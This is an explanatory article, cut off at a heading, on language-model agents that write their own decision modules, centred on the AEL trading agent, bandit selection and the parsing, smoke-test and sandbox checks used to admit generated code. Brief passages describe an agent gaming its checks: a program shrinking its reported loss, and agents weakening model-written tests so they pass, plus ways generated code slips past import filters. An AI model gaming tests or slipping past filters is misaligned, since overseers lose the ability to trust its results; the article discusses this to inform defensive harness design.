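# Language-model agents that write their own decision code and let a bandit algorithm choose it

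## How an agent can write, admit and use its own decision code

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model. The model reads a prompt, the program runs a tool or takes an action, and the result goes into the next prompt. What the model learned in training is stored in numbers called weights. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, determines which tools the model can call, what past experience goes into the prompt and how an answer becomes an action. Engineers usually write the harness by hand, but in some recent agents the language model writes parts of it. This changes the harness without changing the weights, and the agent runs the new code without any person reading it.

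*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent in detail. The agent, Agent Evolving Learning (AEL), manages a small portfolio of shares. Its harness consists of modules, replaceable programs that each make one kind of decision. The planner turns the evidence into a decision, here how much of the portfolio to put in each share. The retrieval policy determines which stored experiences the model sees before it decides. Each kind of module has a pool from which the agent may choose.

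An episode is one decision and its observed outcome. After each batch of episodes, the language model reviews the batch and explains what went wrong, a step called reflection. If results stay poor for long enough, the model writes a new module, a Python class aimed at the failure it has just diagnosed. A parser then builds a syntax tree from the class, the nested structure of statements and expressions that a computer needs before it can run source code. Building the tree shows only that the code is well formed. A smoke test, a short trial run, checks that the class starts and returns something of the right shape. (Xu and colleagues mention both checks for new planners in their main text, but only the parsing in the appendix that prints the generated code.) A class that passes is admitted to the pool, and the agent can use it from then on.

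The earlier steps don't show whether the new class makes good decisions, so the agent finds out by using it. A bandit selects one module for each episode. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns only from the reward of the option it picked. The new class becomes another arm, and the bandit picks it more often if its episodes go well. The procedure has no human gate, meaning that no person has to approve a change before it takes effect.

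### Two classes that the model wrote

Xu and colleagues print two of the generated classes. The model wrote one of them, `MomentumReversalPlanner`, at episode 120 of one run, after a reflection whose conclusion was that the planner in use reacted too slowly when prices turned within the day. For each share, the class multiplies the latest trend score from a momentum tool by the previous one. If the product is negative, the trend has changed sign and the share gets a weight of 0.05. Otherwise, the weight is a tenth of the latest score's absolute value, with a minimum of 0.02. The class then normalises the weights. It never calls a language model, so when the bandit picks this planner, the portfolio weights are calculated by arithmetic alone.

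The other class, `RegimeFilteredRetrieval`, does less. It was added after the agent had been retrieving too many memories of rising markets while prices were falling. The class keeps only memories whose label matches the current market regime (rising, falling or flat), along with general rules that the agent has drawn from experience. If fewer than five items remain, it uses the full store instead. It then ranks the items by relevance and returns the top five.

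A mistake in the planner directly affects the portfolio, while the model may still make sensible decisions if a mistake in the retrieval policy gives it poor material to read. This difference affects how much readers can conclude from AEL, because its main results involve only self-written retrieval policies.

The paper's worked example follows one of these from failure to use. A loss in a falling market led the bandit to favour a wide-ranging retrieval policy less. During reflection, the model attributed the loss to memories from rising markets and later proposed the regime filter, which entered the pool with no track record. Within the next batch of episodes, the mean reward rose from 0.19 to 0.38. This is still below 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero because AEL converts each episode's score from a scale of −1 to 1 into a reward between 0 and 1. The rise is also a single before-and-after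 comparison in one run, and the market was moving at the same time. The records are slightly inconsistent too. The detailed trace places the new policy at episode 84 of the run with random seed 42, while the printed code is labelled as episode 95 of the run with seed 123, so perhaps the model came up with the same idea twice.

### The test bed and its limits

Xu and colleagues tested AEL in a backtest, which runs a trading rule on past market data. The portfolio holds cash and shares of ten large American companies from seven sectors, including Apple, JPMorgan and Exxon. Each episode is one hourly price bar. The agent sets the portfolio's weights, and its score is the portfolio's return over that bar. The 208 episodes run in date order from 6 January to 21 March 2025, with 140 for training, 40 for validation and 28 for the final test. At four bars a day, the test covers seven trading days,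 although its stated dates span two weeks. During the test, the bandit's estimates are frozen, the memory is read-only and the model writes no new code, so the test measures what the agent learned in training.

The model is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The harness runs all twelve of its tools in every episode. Five fetch data such as prices, company accounts and analysts' ratings; four compute quantities such as momentum and risk; and three summarise the evidence as judgements, such as a buy, sell or hold signal. A full run costs about $2.80 in model calls, including about $0.80 for reflection and writing new modules. An hour of a competent reviewer's time costs many times that, so saving money is surely one reason to leave the reviewer out.

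The starting pools contain six planners and five retrieval policies, all written by people. One planner consults every tool in a fixed order and then decides. Another splits the problem into valuation, momentum, sentiment and risk. A third takes a quick look and investigates further only if the signal is ambiguous. Of the other three, one reasons step by step, one checks its own confidence, and one weighs the case for a rise against the case for a fall. The retrieval policies range from using no memory to using everything in the store, with intermediate options such as a window of recent episodes or a compressed digest. The store has three tiers: raw records of episodes, patterns that the agent distils from those records every ten episodes, and rules, which the agent promotes from patterns that keep recurring.

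Xu and colleagues also ran the retrieval system on customer support, where an agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sends each message in an artificial stream of tickets to one of eight destinations. Each run has 160 episodes, split evenly across four phases in which the style and content of the tickets change.

Two facts limit what the share-trading case can establish. First, AEL traded no real money, and its orders could not affect the historical prices it was tested on. Second, in the default configuration, which produced the headline results, the language model writes only retrieval policies, the rules for what to retrieve from memory, while the planner and the tools stay fixed. Self-written planners run only in a fuller variant that the paper labels EAEL. Xu and colleagues left planner evolution off by default because it lowered the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the variability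 of returns, usually on an annual scale. An appendix lists all six planners as the pool for the main benchmark, but the main text states explicitly that the default keeps one planner throughout. The headline results therefore do not show that AEL successfully wrote its own trading rules.

### From robot programs to self-evolving agents

Letting a model write the program that acts is an older idea than AEL. In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps what the robot perceives to what it does. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write such rules in Python. Earlier systems had the model choose from a list of ready-made skills, so to move a can a bit to the right, they needed a skill for that kind of movement. The model in *Code as Policies* instead wrote code to close the gripper on the can, read the position, add 0.1 to one coordinate and let go. An automatic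 check barred a few risky constructions before the program ran. Like AEL, the system used syntax trees, but it searched them for functions that the program called and that did not yet exist, then asked the model to write those as well. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, credits this work with crystallising the approach.

A program in *Code as Policies* answers one instruction. Later programs can call its functions, but the system does not check whether an old program is worth keeping. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adds such a check to an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes a program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel, runs it in the game, reads the errors and rewrites it. The program joins a library of skills only when a second instance of GPT-4, acting as critic, confirms that the task is complete. After four failed rounds, the agent turns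 to another task. For each new task, the agent searches the library for the five skills whose descriptions best match it, and GPT-4 can build on them. The model's weights do not change, and no human intervenes. The library seems to matter most for the hardest items. One of three runs with the library produced a diamond tool and none did without it, though three runs are very few.

Voyager chooses old code by its similarity to the current task. It keeps no running score of how well each skill has worked, which a bandit does. Like AEL, *BOAD* (2025) combines a bandit with generated options. The language model writes sub-agents for software engineering, such as one that locates the source of a reported fault, and the bandit picks several to work together in each round. BOAD adds a new sub-agent with probability θ/(θ + n), where n is the number already in the archive and θ is a constant, so it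 adds sub-agents often at first and mostly reuses existing ones as the archive fills.

By 2025 there were enough such systems for surveys to start defining the category. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as self-evolving if it uses its own experience to change its parameters, context, tools or architecture so that it does better later. The change must persist, and the agent must be able to explore or learn on its own initiative. The survey lists Voyager as an example. *Code as Policies* seems not to qualify, because its programs respond to instructions rather than to lessons from earlier attempts. The survey also describes evolution without any human intervention as an aspiration, not yet the norm.

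The field has grown quickly since. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, catalogue 108 methods by which agents that write software improve themselves: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from the first three quarters of 2026. They picked the entries by hand, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field's growth. Only five of the methods use human judgements as evidence for building or selecting their changes, while 99 use the results of running code.

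*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, reserves the term "structural self-evolution" for trading systems that change their strategy code, update procedures or organisation. An agent that only stores and reflects on memories may adapt within a fixed architecture. AEL's self-written planners clearly meet the structural definition. Its self-written retrieval policies are a borderline case because they are new code that supports memory.

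### Generated, admitted, chosen

A builder has to distinguish three events that descriptions of these agents often conflate. The model generates code, which at that point is only text. The system then admits the code, making it available for use. Finally, something chooses the code for a particular decision. Zhou and colleagues distinguish generating code from admitting it in their notation, using one symbol for the agent as an update would make it and another for the agent after the system has accepted or refused that update. They also distinguish between observing a problem, proposing a change, adopting it and reusing it. In their view, commercial products often conflate proposing a change with validating it, having the authority to make it and determining where it may apply.

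Systems differ most in the tests they require before admitting new code. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes agents that work through a computer's command line and revise their own harness. A revised harness must first run, and may also undergo a behavioural check, which tests whether it gives the wanted outputs on given inputs. The system then screens it on related tasks, tests it in a set of fresh, repeated runs, and adopts it only if its overall pass rate beats the baseline. AEL instead admits a class once it parses and starts, then measures it through the bandit.

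That means relying heavily on the reward. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the estimate of a candidate change's usefulness from the safety and authorisation evidence that the system requires before committing to the change. It argues that success on the task at hand raises the estimate but does not authorise wider use. Even the required evidence shows compliance only with the controls that somebody thought to include. In AEL, the bandit's reward serves as the usefulness estimate, and the required evidence is a syntax tree and at most a smoke test. A run of good rewards makes the bandit pick a module more often but adds nothing to the evidence the system had when it admitted the code. The bandit can collect those rewards only by letting the module make decisions, which risks no money in a backtest but would mean placing trades in a live account.

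## Asking the model for new decision code

Trying a new module takes episodes that the agent could have used for modules it has already tested. The builder therefore has to decide when the agent should ask the language model for a new module, what information to give the model first, and how much of the agent the model may rewrite.

### When to ask

AEL reflects after every batch of episodes, which Xu and colleagues call a slow window, but asks the model for new code much less often. In the variant that evolves planners, the model writes a new planner after one has failed for three slow windows in a row. For retrieval policies, the agent checks every five slow windows, starting after the tenth, and asks for new code only if the average reward across the pool is below 0.4. The bandit can avoid one bad policy by picking another, but switching doesn't help when the whole pool does badly.

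In a market, three failures in a row are weak evidence that a planner's code is at fault. The list of AEL's settings gives the failure threshold in days, which suggests that a slow window is one trading day and that training has 35 of them. If a planner fails half of its windows by chance, 35 windows will contain at least one streak of three failures about 94% of the time. One run produced 49 reflections, so the windows may be shorter, and with 49 windows the figure is 98%. The trigger would therefore almost certainly fire even if such a planner's code had no fault to fix.

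The retrieval trigger looks too strict. Over the training episodes of five runs, the five original policies had average rewards between 0.45 and 0.52, so the pool falls below the 0.4 threshold only in an unusually bad stretch. It also isn't clear that the request for the regime filter followed the rule. The two policies in use averaged 0.41 and 0.49 in episodes 78 to 82, and a single loss at episode 83 then set off the reflection that led to the filter. A builder who copies this design should log the value that triggers each request, to be able to check later whether the trigger worked as intended.

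Xu and colleagues also studied timing in simulations where no model wrote code. They prepared the new option in advance and varied only the rule for adding it. One simulation used a stream of 1,200 support tickets. In the last phase, a policy could no longer tell from a ticket's text alone where to send it and also needed technical data about the request. Checking every 80 episodes instead of every 40 delayed the new policy from episode 920 to episode 960 and lowered accuracy in that phase from 86% to 77%. Lowering the reward threshold from 0.58 to 0.50 caused the same delay and loss of accuracy.

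These thresholds make sense only relative to the agent's normal reward, and it is easy to set them wrongly. In another simulation, Xu and colleagues wanted reflection to add an option only when the reward had fallen well below its usual level, which they say is near 0.40. But they set the threshold at 0.42, above that level, so the condition would hold much of the time and the trigger would behave rather like a fixed schedule.

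A truly fixed schedule is simpler because it needs no threshold. *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading agent that revises its own instructions every N trading days, however well it has done. The model's input therefore covers good periods as well as bad ones, but the model has to propose a revision even when nothing is wrong. Xu and colleagues argue for triggers but did not run AEL on a fixed schedule for comparison. The simulations show that a late request can do a lot of harm, but they do not show that waiting for a failure is the best way to time requests.

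### What to show the model

After each slow window, AEL gives the model four kinds of information. The first is a summary for each share, with the planner used, the score and whether the agent predicted the direction correctly. The second is the accuracy of each tool over the window. The third is market data that the planner did not have: the returns of each sector, the level of volatility and how closely the shares moved together. The fourth is the model's own last three reflections.

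The model returns an explanation of the results, a label for the market regime and a confidence score. The explanation goes into the planner's prompt at the next episode. If the agent asks for a new retrieval policy, the request also includes the explanation and the memory store. Xu and colleagues call this "diagnose before prescribe" because the model must explain why results got worse before it proposes a change.

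The market data give the model hindsight, which is reasonable once the window is over. In a backtest, though, the file with the window's prices usually contains later prices too. The builder has to end the data for each reflection where the window ends, or the new code may draw on those later prices.

AEL keeps the explanations out of the memory store, so the agent cannot later retrieve a mistaken one as if it were experience. But the input to each reflection includes the previous three, so a wrong explanation can still influence the next one.

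Kim and colleagues explain that a score alone is not enough, because a loss may come from poor analysis or from a shock that no analysis could have anticipated, and a gain may be luck. Their agent therefore records its allocation, its reason for each asset's weight, and the returns that followed. In a separate call, the language model reads these records and revises the instructions. It must link its findings to specific lines of the current text, which should discourage a general rewrite.

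### Whether the diagnoses are accurate

A diagnosis helps only if it is right, and language models can write plausible explanations for almost any result. Xu and colleagues ran three tests, two of which used the 49 reflections from the run with random seed 42.

They first compared the model's regime labels with a fixed rule. The rule called a market rising if the average sector return was positive and volatility was not near its recent peak. It called a market falling if the average return was negative and prices had dropped by more than 1.5% from a high. It called everything else flat. The model agreed with the rule in 40 of 49 windows, or 82%. Shuffled labels would agree about 39% of the time, and always guessing the most common regime would agree 47% of the time. Near a change of regime, where a correct label would be most useful, the model agreed with the rule in only five of nine windows.

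This test is easier than it looks because the model had already received the sector returns and the level of volatility, two of the quantities in the rule. The result shows that the model can summarise market data correctly, but not that it identified why the agent lost money.

The second test assessed the explanations more directly. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger Anthropic model, compared each reflection with the results of its window and scored it from 0 to 5. The averages were 3.9 for agreement with the facts, 3.6 for making a testable claim, and 3.4 for giving advice the agent could act on. About a quarter of the reflections gave no advice. These scores are decent, but they come from one language model grading another's explanations.

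In the third test, Xu and colleagues replaced each reflection with one from a different window of the same run. The replacements had the same style and length but did not match the events. The Sharpe ratio fell from 2.13 to 1.54. This was slightly worse than the 1.68 achieved with memory and no reflection, although Xu and colleagues describe it as marginally better.

This is the best evidence that the content of the reflections matters, but it is not strong. Each condition had five runs, with standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.71. On a standard t-test, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The experiment also can't separate the two uses of a reflection, because shuffling changes what the planner reads at every episode and may also change the few requests for new code. Testing whether a correct diagnosis leads to better code would require comparing the modules the model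 writes when given correct diagnoses with those it writes when given shuffled ones, with everything else held constant.

### How much the model may rewrite

AEL allows the smallest change to code. The model writes one class, and a fixed interface sets what the class receives and must return. The model cannot change the code that fetches prices, calculates returns and updates the bandit. The old modules stay in the pool, so the agent can go back to them.

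*ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a program for one well-defined task. An evaluator then runs and scores the program. One of the tasks is itself a bandit problem, where the program must choose among options whose rewards drift over time. The others are planning a delivery route, packing items into bins and setting up the training of a neural network that solves an equation from fluid dynamics. The evaluator determines what counts as a valid answer. A route, for example, must visit every stop exactly once and return to the start.

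Unlike AEL, ATLAS trains the model that writes the code, a very small one with about a billion weights. The system compares pairs of the model's programs, marks the higher-scoring program in each pair as preferred, and trains the model to produce programs more like it. Of three larger models, one suggests changes to the programs, another adjusts the training settings, and the third decides when a newer version of the code-writing model should become the reference point that limits how far training can change it.

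On the bandit task, ATLAS did only slightly better than FunSearch, which keeps the best programs and asks for more without training the model that writes them. ATLAS improved its score by 20.71% from its starting point, and FunSearch improved by 20.16%. The gap was larger on the fluid equation, where ATLAS's final error was about a sixth of FunSearch's. Someone with an ordinary bandit problem could reasonably skip the training.

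The fluid task also shows why the measure of success has to stay outside the code that the model may rewrite. In that task, the program defines the loss, which is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A program could make the loss look smaller by multiplying it by a small number, so Jeon and colleagues ranked the programs with a fixed measure of error that the model could not change.

### A whole allocation function

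Xu and colleagues compared AEL with a baseline they call HyperAgent, in which the model rewrites the entire function that allocates the portfolio. The first version of the function gives every share the same weight. In each of 20 generations, the model writes a new version and the system runs it on the training data. The system keeps a version that passes validation if its Sharpe ratio is no more than 0.05 below the best so far. The model also gets the exact names of the fields that the tools return, so its code doesn't rely on guessed names.

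In the run with seed 42, the starting function had a Sharpe ratio of −0.974 on the training data. Generation 0 began to use the tools' signals and raised the ratio to −0.438. The system then accepted generation 1 at −0.670 and generation 2 at −0.464. All 17 remaining generations failed validation, so the agent tested no further strategies.

The program accepted generation 1 with a ratio 0.232 below the best so far, although the stated margin was 0.05. Either the program used a different rule or the log contains a mistake.

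Xu and colleagues attribute the failed generations to increasingly complicated code, which tried to import libraries that the sandbox blocked or to read data in ways it did not support. (A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted code.) They describe the baseline's only feedback as one Sharpe ratio per generation. The model cannot learn from a Sharpe ratio that an import is forbidden. Listing the permitted libraries in the prompt might have prevented many of these failures, and so might returning the error message and asking again, as Voyager does in Minecraft.

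The three working versions did not clearly help either. The final function from this run did better in training than holding every share at equal weight, but in the test period its Sharpe ratio was 0.50, compared with 0.70 for equal weights.

The mean Sharpe ratio for this baseline is uncertain. The main results give 0.72 over five runs, but the appendix that examines the baseline gives 0.46. The five individual results in that appendix are 0.50, 0.69, 0.83, −0.32 and 0.69, which average about 0.48. Both reported means are far below AEL's 2.13, but only the lower one implies that rewriting the function made the portfolio worse, since 0.72 is about as good as equal weights.

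Xu and colleagues conclude that changing one module at a time works better than rewriting code without such limits. The comparison can't really support this, because AEL and HyperAgent differ in much more than the size of the change. AEL calls the model about 400 times in a run, against about 20 for HyperAgent, and its reflections contain far more information than a single ratio. The AEL variant that evolves planners is a closer match to HyperAgent, and its Sharpe ratio is only 0.41, so a fixed interface evidently did not make trading rules easy to write.

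### The original Hyperagents

The baseline is also a much reduced version of the system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The full system lets the model edit the agent's whole codebase, including the part that proposes later edits. The model has access to the results of earlier evaluations and the number of attempts left. The system archives every working version, so a later attempt can start from an older version if changes to the latest one stop helping. The main experiments outside coding used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a larger model than AEL's Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran for 100 iterations.

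With these resources, large rewrites worked. On a task of predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median accuracy over five runs rose from zero to 71%. The zero is a little misleading, since the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. On a task of designing rewards for training a robot, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When each new version replaced the last, without an archive, the scores on the two tasks were only zero and 0.12, respectively. AEL's HyperAgent had a smaller model, a fifth of the attempts and much less information, so its failure is weak evidence about how well a model could rewrite a whole program under better conditions.

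In the main experiments, the model could not edit the evaluator, the task data or the rule that selected which version to build on. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let it edit this selection rule, starting from random choice. In every run, it wrote a well-known type of bandit rule, which favours versions with good scores but gives a bonus to those it has tried less often. The model's rules led to an average score of 0.49 on the two tasks, against 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the rule that people had written. None of these differences was statistically significant, so builders have little reason yet to let the model write the selection rule.

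### Prose instead of code

In EvolveTrade, the model revises the agent's system prompt, which the agent reads before each decision, and changes no permanent code. The prompt covers which tools to use, how to check a signal and how much risk to take. The agent trades 15 large American stocks once a day and has tools for getting prices and news and for running Python.

Revising the agent's prose instructions can still change what it computes, because the agent writes temporary Python code as it works. With fixed instructions, the agent calculated the same five quantities nearly every day, whether the market was rising, falling or flat. With revised instructions, it began to estimate possible large losses when the market fell in April 2025, and to use trend measures when the market rose in September.

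More suitable calculations did not always improve results. Kim and colleagues report that EvolveTrade, using GPT-5-mini, had a Sharpe ratio of 5.12 in January 2025, against 2.87 for the same kind of agent with fixed instructions. In September the ratios were 8.43 and 6.45. But in April, when the agent had added its new measures of risk, its ratio was −2.53, worse than the fixed agent's −1.54. Each test covered only one month, so the ratios are very noisy. A simple moving-average rule, with no language model, beat EvolveTrade in both January and September.

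Two further comparisons suggest that the size of the change matters less than what the agent can do with it. An agent that could revise its trading strategy but not its instructions for using tools did worse than EvolveTrade in all three months. An agent that had no tools but revised its instructions did worse in all three months than a similar agent that did not revise them. Perhaps new instructions help mainly when they lead the agent to gather or calculate something new.

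Prose is easier for a person to read than code, and a badly worded instruction will not crash the program. But AEL's automatic checks would not help with prompts, because a system prompt has no syntax tree and an agent with bad instructions will usually still start and return portfolio weights of the right shape.

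## What parsing, smoke tests and sandboxes establish

A harness can check a new module before it makes any decisions. The usual checks, from least to most demanding, are that the code parses, uses only permitted imports and calls, has the class and method the harness expects, runs once on sample input, and stays within limits on time, memory, files and network access. These checks take little computation, but a module can pass all five and still make bad decisions.

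### From source text to a syntax tree

The function below condenses the weighting rule of AEL's `MomentumReversalPlanner` into three lines. It takes a share's latest and previous trend scores and returns the share's weight before normalisation.

```python
def weight(now, before):
    turned = now * before < 0
    return 0.05 if turned else max(0.02, 0.1 * abs(now))
```

Python first splits this text into tokens: names, numbers, operators, and markers for line ends and indentation. The parser then fits the tokens to the grammar of the language. The word `def` has to start a function definition, which needs a name, a list of arguments and a body. In the second line, multiplication takes priority over comparison, so the parser groups `now * before` first and then compares the product with zero. The result is a tree. The version here is slightly simplified and uses the labels from the documentation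 of Python's *ast* module:

```
FunctionDef weight(now, before)
├─ Assign turned
│   └─ Compare <
│       ├─ BinOp *
│       │   ├─ Name now
│       │   └─ Name before
│       └─ Constant 0
└─ Return
    └─ IfExp
        ├─ test: Name turned
        ├─ if true: Constant 0.05
        └─ if false: Call max
            ├─ Constant 0.02
            └─ BinOp *
                ├─ Constant 0.1
                └─ Call abs
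                    └─ Name now
```

If a bracket is missing, the tokens fit no grammar rule and the parser stops with an error. But the syntax tree holds `abs` only as a name, so if the model had written `asb`, the tree would have the same shape and the code would still parse. The tree also doesn't show what a trend score is or whether 0.05 is a sensible weight.

Parsing doesn't even guarantee that Python can run the code. Compilation, the next step, can reveal further errors, and *Improve the docs of ast.parse regarding differences with compile()* (2021) added a warning about this to Python's official documentation. A comment in the Python issue tracker gives the example of `break`, a statement for leaving a loop, which parses even when there is no loop to leave. A builder should also compile the code, which takes one more line. Both steps take almost no time for a module of a few dozen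 lines, since parsing time grows only in proportion to the length of the code, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Current models rarely write code that fails to parse. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh et al., 2026) tested 17 language models on writing trading strategies from 400 descriptions, mostly from online forums and trading sites. On the first attempt, only 0.3% of the programs failed to compile, but 26.8% failed when run on past prices and another 17.8% ran without ever making a trade. A harness that only parses new code would have admitted nearly all of these programs.

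### Permitted imports and calls

Once the harness has the syntax tree, it can search it for anything the builder has banned. Imports and function calls have their own node types, so a filter can compare the names in them with a list. *STELP* (2026) describes a filter that can block outside packages and check calls against the tools the agent has. Its example is a flight-booking program that calls a tool the model invented.

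*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a much stricter filter for an agent that answers questions about medicines. The agent's programs may import only four standard modules and call only listed built-in functions. They may not contain `while` loops, class definitions or several other constructions. When a program breaks these rules, the agent instead runs an ordinary search with the original question.

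Passing the filter proves only that the forbidden names and constructions do not appear where the filter looks. The program may still be able to do the forbidden things, because Python code can often reach the same function in several ways, some of them through objects that the harness passes to the program. DrugClaw therefore puts a further barrier between the program and those objects. *SpatialClaw* (2026), which describes an agent that writes code to reason about space in images, adds a second filter that searches the program's text for suspicious patterns, because some ordinary-looking method calls write files and can get past the first filter.

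Both kinds of filter depend on what the builder thought to list. A list of permitted items is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because code that uses a forgotten item is then rejected rather than admitted. Either filter takes little computation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* puts the typical number of rules at 50 to 100, and the program only has to apply them to each node of the tree.

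### The required class and method

The planner printed in AEL has a main method called `plan`, and the printed retrieval policy has one called `retrieve`. A harness can check the syntax tree to confirm that a new class has the right method to call, with the right number of arguments. This check doesn't show what the method will return, because Python does not fix that before the code runs.

Reading the syntax tree takes almost no compute, but a builder may find it easier to import the new module and inspect the class directly. Importing is riskier because it runs every statement outside the module's functions. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent framework for research groups that run their own models, and its sandbox is active from the first import for this reason. The sandbox comes last in the order of checks, but it has to start before the harness imports anything.

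### One run on sample input

When a smoke test runs a planner, the harness can require it to return one finite, non-negative weight per share. This would catch the misspelled `asb`. It would probably also catch many of the failed runs that Khoroshilov and colleagues recorded, since most of those came from misusing the trading library, for example by giving an indicator the wrong arguments.

One run tests only the path that the sample takes through the code. With scores of 0.8 and −0.2, `weight` returns 0.05 without reaching `max` or `abs`, so a spelling mistake there would go undetected. A second sample with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would expose it. A builder should include at least one sample for each branch, and can list the branches from the syntax tree.

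Missing data causes a subtler problem, which could affect both of the classes that AEL prints. The planner looks up the previous trend scores under the name `prev_momentum` and uses an empty set if it finds none. Every previous score then counts as zero, so the product is never negative and the rule for reversals never applies. The retrieval policy looks up the current market regime in the same way and uses "unknown" if the field is missing. Few memories would carry that label, so the policy would usually find fewer than five items and use the full store, unfiltered. Both classes would still run and return output of the right shape.

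The remedy is to make missing or mismatched data cause an error. The agent in SpatialClaw attaches frame numbers to everything it measures in a video, and combining data from different frames raises an exception immediately. A trading harness could do the same with each price bar's timestamp and forbid default values for any field a module needs.

A smoke test takes one call to the module, and the sample can come from a stored episode. The model that wrote the module should not also write the test. *MuninAI* keeps model-written tests out of its loop because an agent would probably learn to pass them by weakening them. The framework also labels each piece of code as executed, compiled or linted (checked for suspicious patterns without running it), so users can tell whether the code has run. AEL could store such a label with each module in the pool.

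### Limits on time, memory, files and network

To sandbox generated code, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends copying it into a temporary container, running it there and collecting the output. The container is an isolated environment with its own files, so code that deletes files deletes only the container's. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) ran generated trading code in a sandbox that blocked access to files and the network, and allowed two mathematical libraries and ten seconds of running time.

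A pass proves that one run stayed within the limits. A planner that finishes quickly on ten shares and a short price history may take far longer on more data, so the limits must apply to every later run. A filter that bans `while` loops still needs a time limit, because a nested `for` loop can run for hours. In DrugClaw, the time limit stopped fewer than 0.5% of calls.

The sandbox does not protect the portfolio, because the planner's job is to output weights, and the sandbox lets them out even if they are disastrous. A builder can limit this damage separately by checking the weights before they become an order, for example by capping how much of the portfolio one share may take up. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a controller for coding agents that restricts which commands can run, how long they can run and how long their output can be. The paper states that these restrictions amount to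 neither formal safety nor formal verification.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that parsing, filtering, starting a container and checking the output take 0.3 to 0.8 seconds in total. Even if AEL started a new container for each of its 208 episodes, this would add only one to three minutes to a run, which is too little to justify leaving out the sandbox.

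### A faulty planner that passes all five checks

The three-line `weight` function is wrong, but it parses and compiles, imports nothing, and calls only `max` and `abs`. The full class has the required method and, given suitable sample input, returns a positive weight for each share almost instantly, without reading or writing any files.

The model described the class as reducing a position when momentum reverses. But a share with a trend score of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.03 if its previous score was 0.2, and 0.05 if its previous score was −0.2, so the reversal makes the position larger. This happens whenever the latest score is between −0.5 and 0.5. An example elsewhere in the paper gives a strongly rising share a score of 0.8, which suggests that scores run from −1 to 1 and that the fault affects about half of that range.

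The function also ignores the direction of the trend. A share whose score goes from −0.6 to −0.8 is falling steeply and gets a weight of 0.08, more than twice the weight of a share rising gently at 0.3. AEL cannot bet against a share, so the planner would hold more of the one that is falling fast. The function might make money in some markets, since falling shares sometimes recover, but it does not match its description. Normalisation doesn't help if it only rescales the weights.

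Faults of this kind are common. Wang, Wang and He gave language models instructions in traders' slang and compared the resulting programs bar by bar with correct reference programs on two years of Bitcoin prices. They counted a program as a silent failure if it ran but matched the reference's position on fewer than 90% of the bars where either program held or called for a position. All 200 programs by Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than AEL's, ran without error, but 55 (27.5%) were silent failures. For a Claude Haiku model, from the same family as AEL's, 80.6% of 800 tasks ended in silent failure.

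These strategies were more complicated than AEL's planner, and some of the mismatches may come from ambiguous instructions, so the rates don't apply directly to AEL. But the faults could occur in almost any trading code. In one, the program moved a stop (the price at which it sells to limit a loss) on every bar instead of fixing it relative to the purchase price. In another, the program waited for the price to exceed a recent high but included the current bar in that high, so the condition could never hold.

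Having another model read the code did not help. Wang and colleagues ran the Opus programs through the language-model judge that Khoroshilov and colleagues use as their final check, and it passed all 55 silent failures. The judge did reject all seven programs in a control test where the code implemented an entirely different strategy. Khoroshilov and colleagues report that only 2.7% of first attempts traded but did not match the description, and this figure is surely too low.

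### Which checks AEL ran

Xu and colleagues describe their checks inconsistently. They state no requirement for retrieval policies in the main text, and their training pseudocode creates a new policy and adds it to the pool in a single step. But in the appendix they say that both printed classes were "validated via AST parsing", and they don't mention the smoke test that they require for planners in the main text.

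The planner may have had a smoke test that the appendix doesn't mention. The sentence is also careless in saying that LinUCB, the bandit for planners, accepted both classes into the pool. AEL uses a different bandit for retrieval policies, and a bandit chooses only among modules already in the pool. Only the code that Xu and colleagues released could show which checks ran.

The gap matters most for the retrieval policies, because they are the only self-written code behind AEL's main results. Parsing is the only one of the five checks that the paper documents for them, and it is the weakest. A retrieval policy with a misspelled name in its code could have entered the pool and crashed the first time the bandit picked it. The paper does not explain what the agent would do then, or what reward the bandit would record.

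### Why no checker can decide every case

No checker can read every possible module and correctly determine what it will do. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem states that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

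The proof can be adapted to planners. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a planner will ever put more than 20% of the portfolio in one share. For any program P, we could then write a planner that first runs P and then puts 50% in Apple. This planner breaks the 20% limit if P finishes and never returns any weights if P runs forever, so we could tell from the checker's answer whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

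The theorem covers all possible programs and inputs, but a builder needs much less. A builder can check whether a planner returns acceptable weights on one given input within ten seconds by running it for ten seconds. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, but Wang and colleagues could compare two programs on one fixed series of prices. Restricting the language also helps, because a module that may use only arithmetic, comparisons and loops of fixed length always finishes, and many of its properties can be proved.

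The harness had no behavioural check that would have caught the fault in AEL's planner, though Rice's theorem did not rule one out. The weighting rule is three lines of arithmetic, and a check that a reversal never increases a share's weight would have failed on the first reasonable example.

### False rejections

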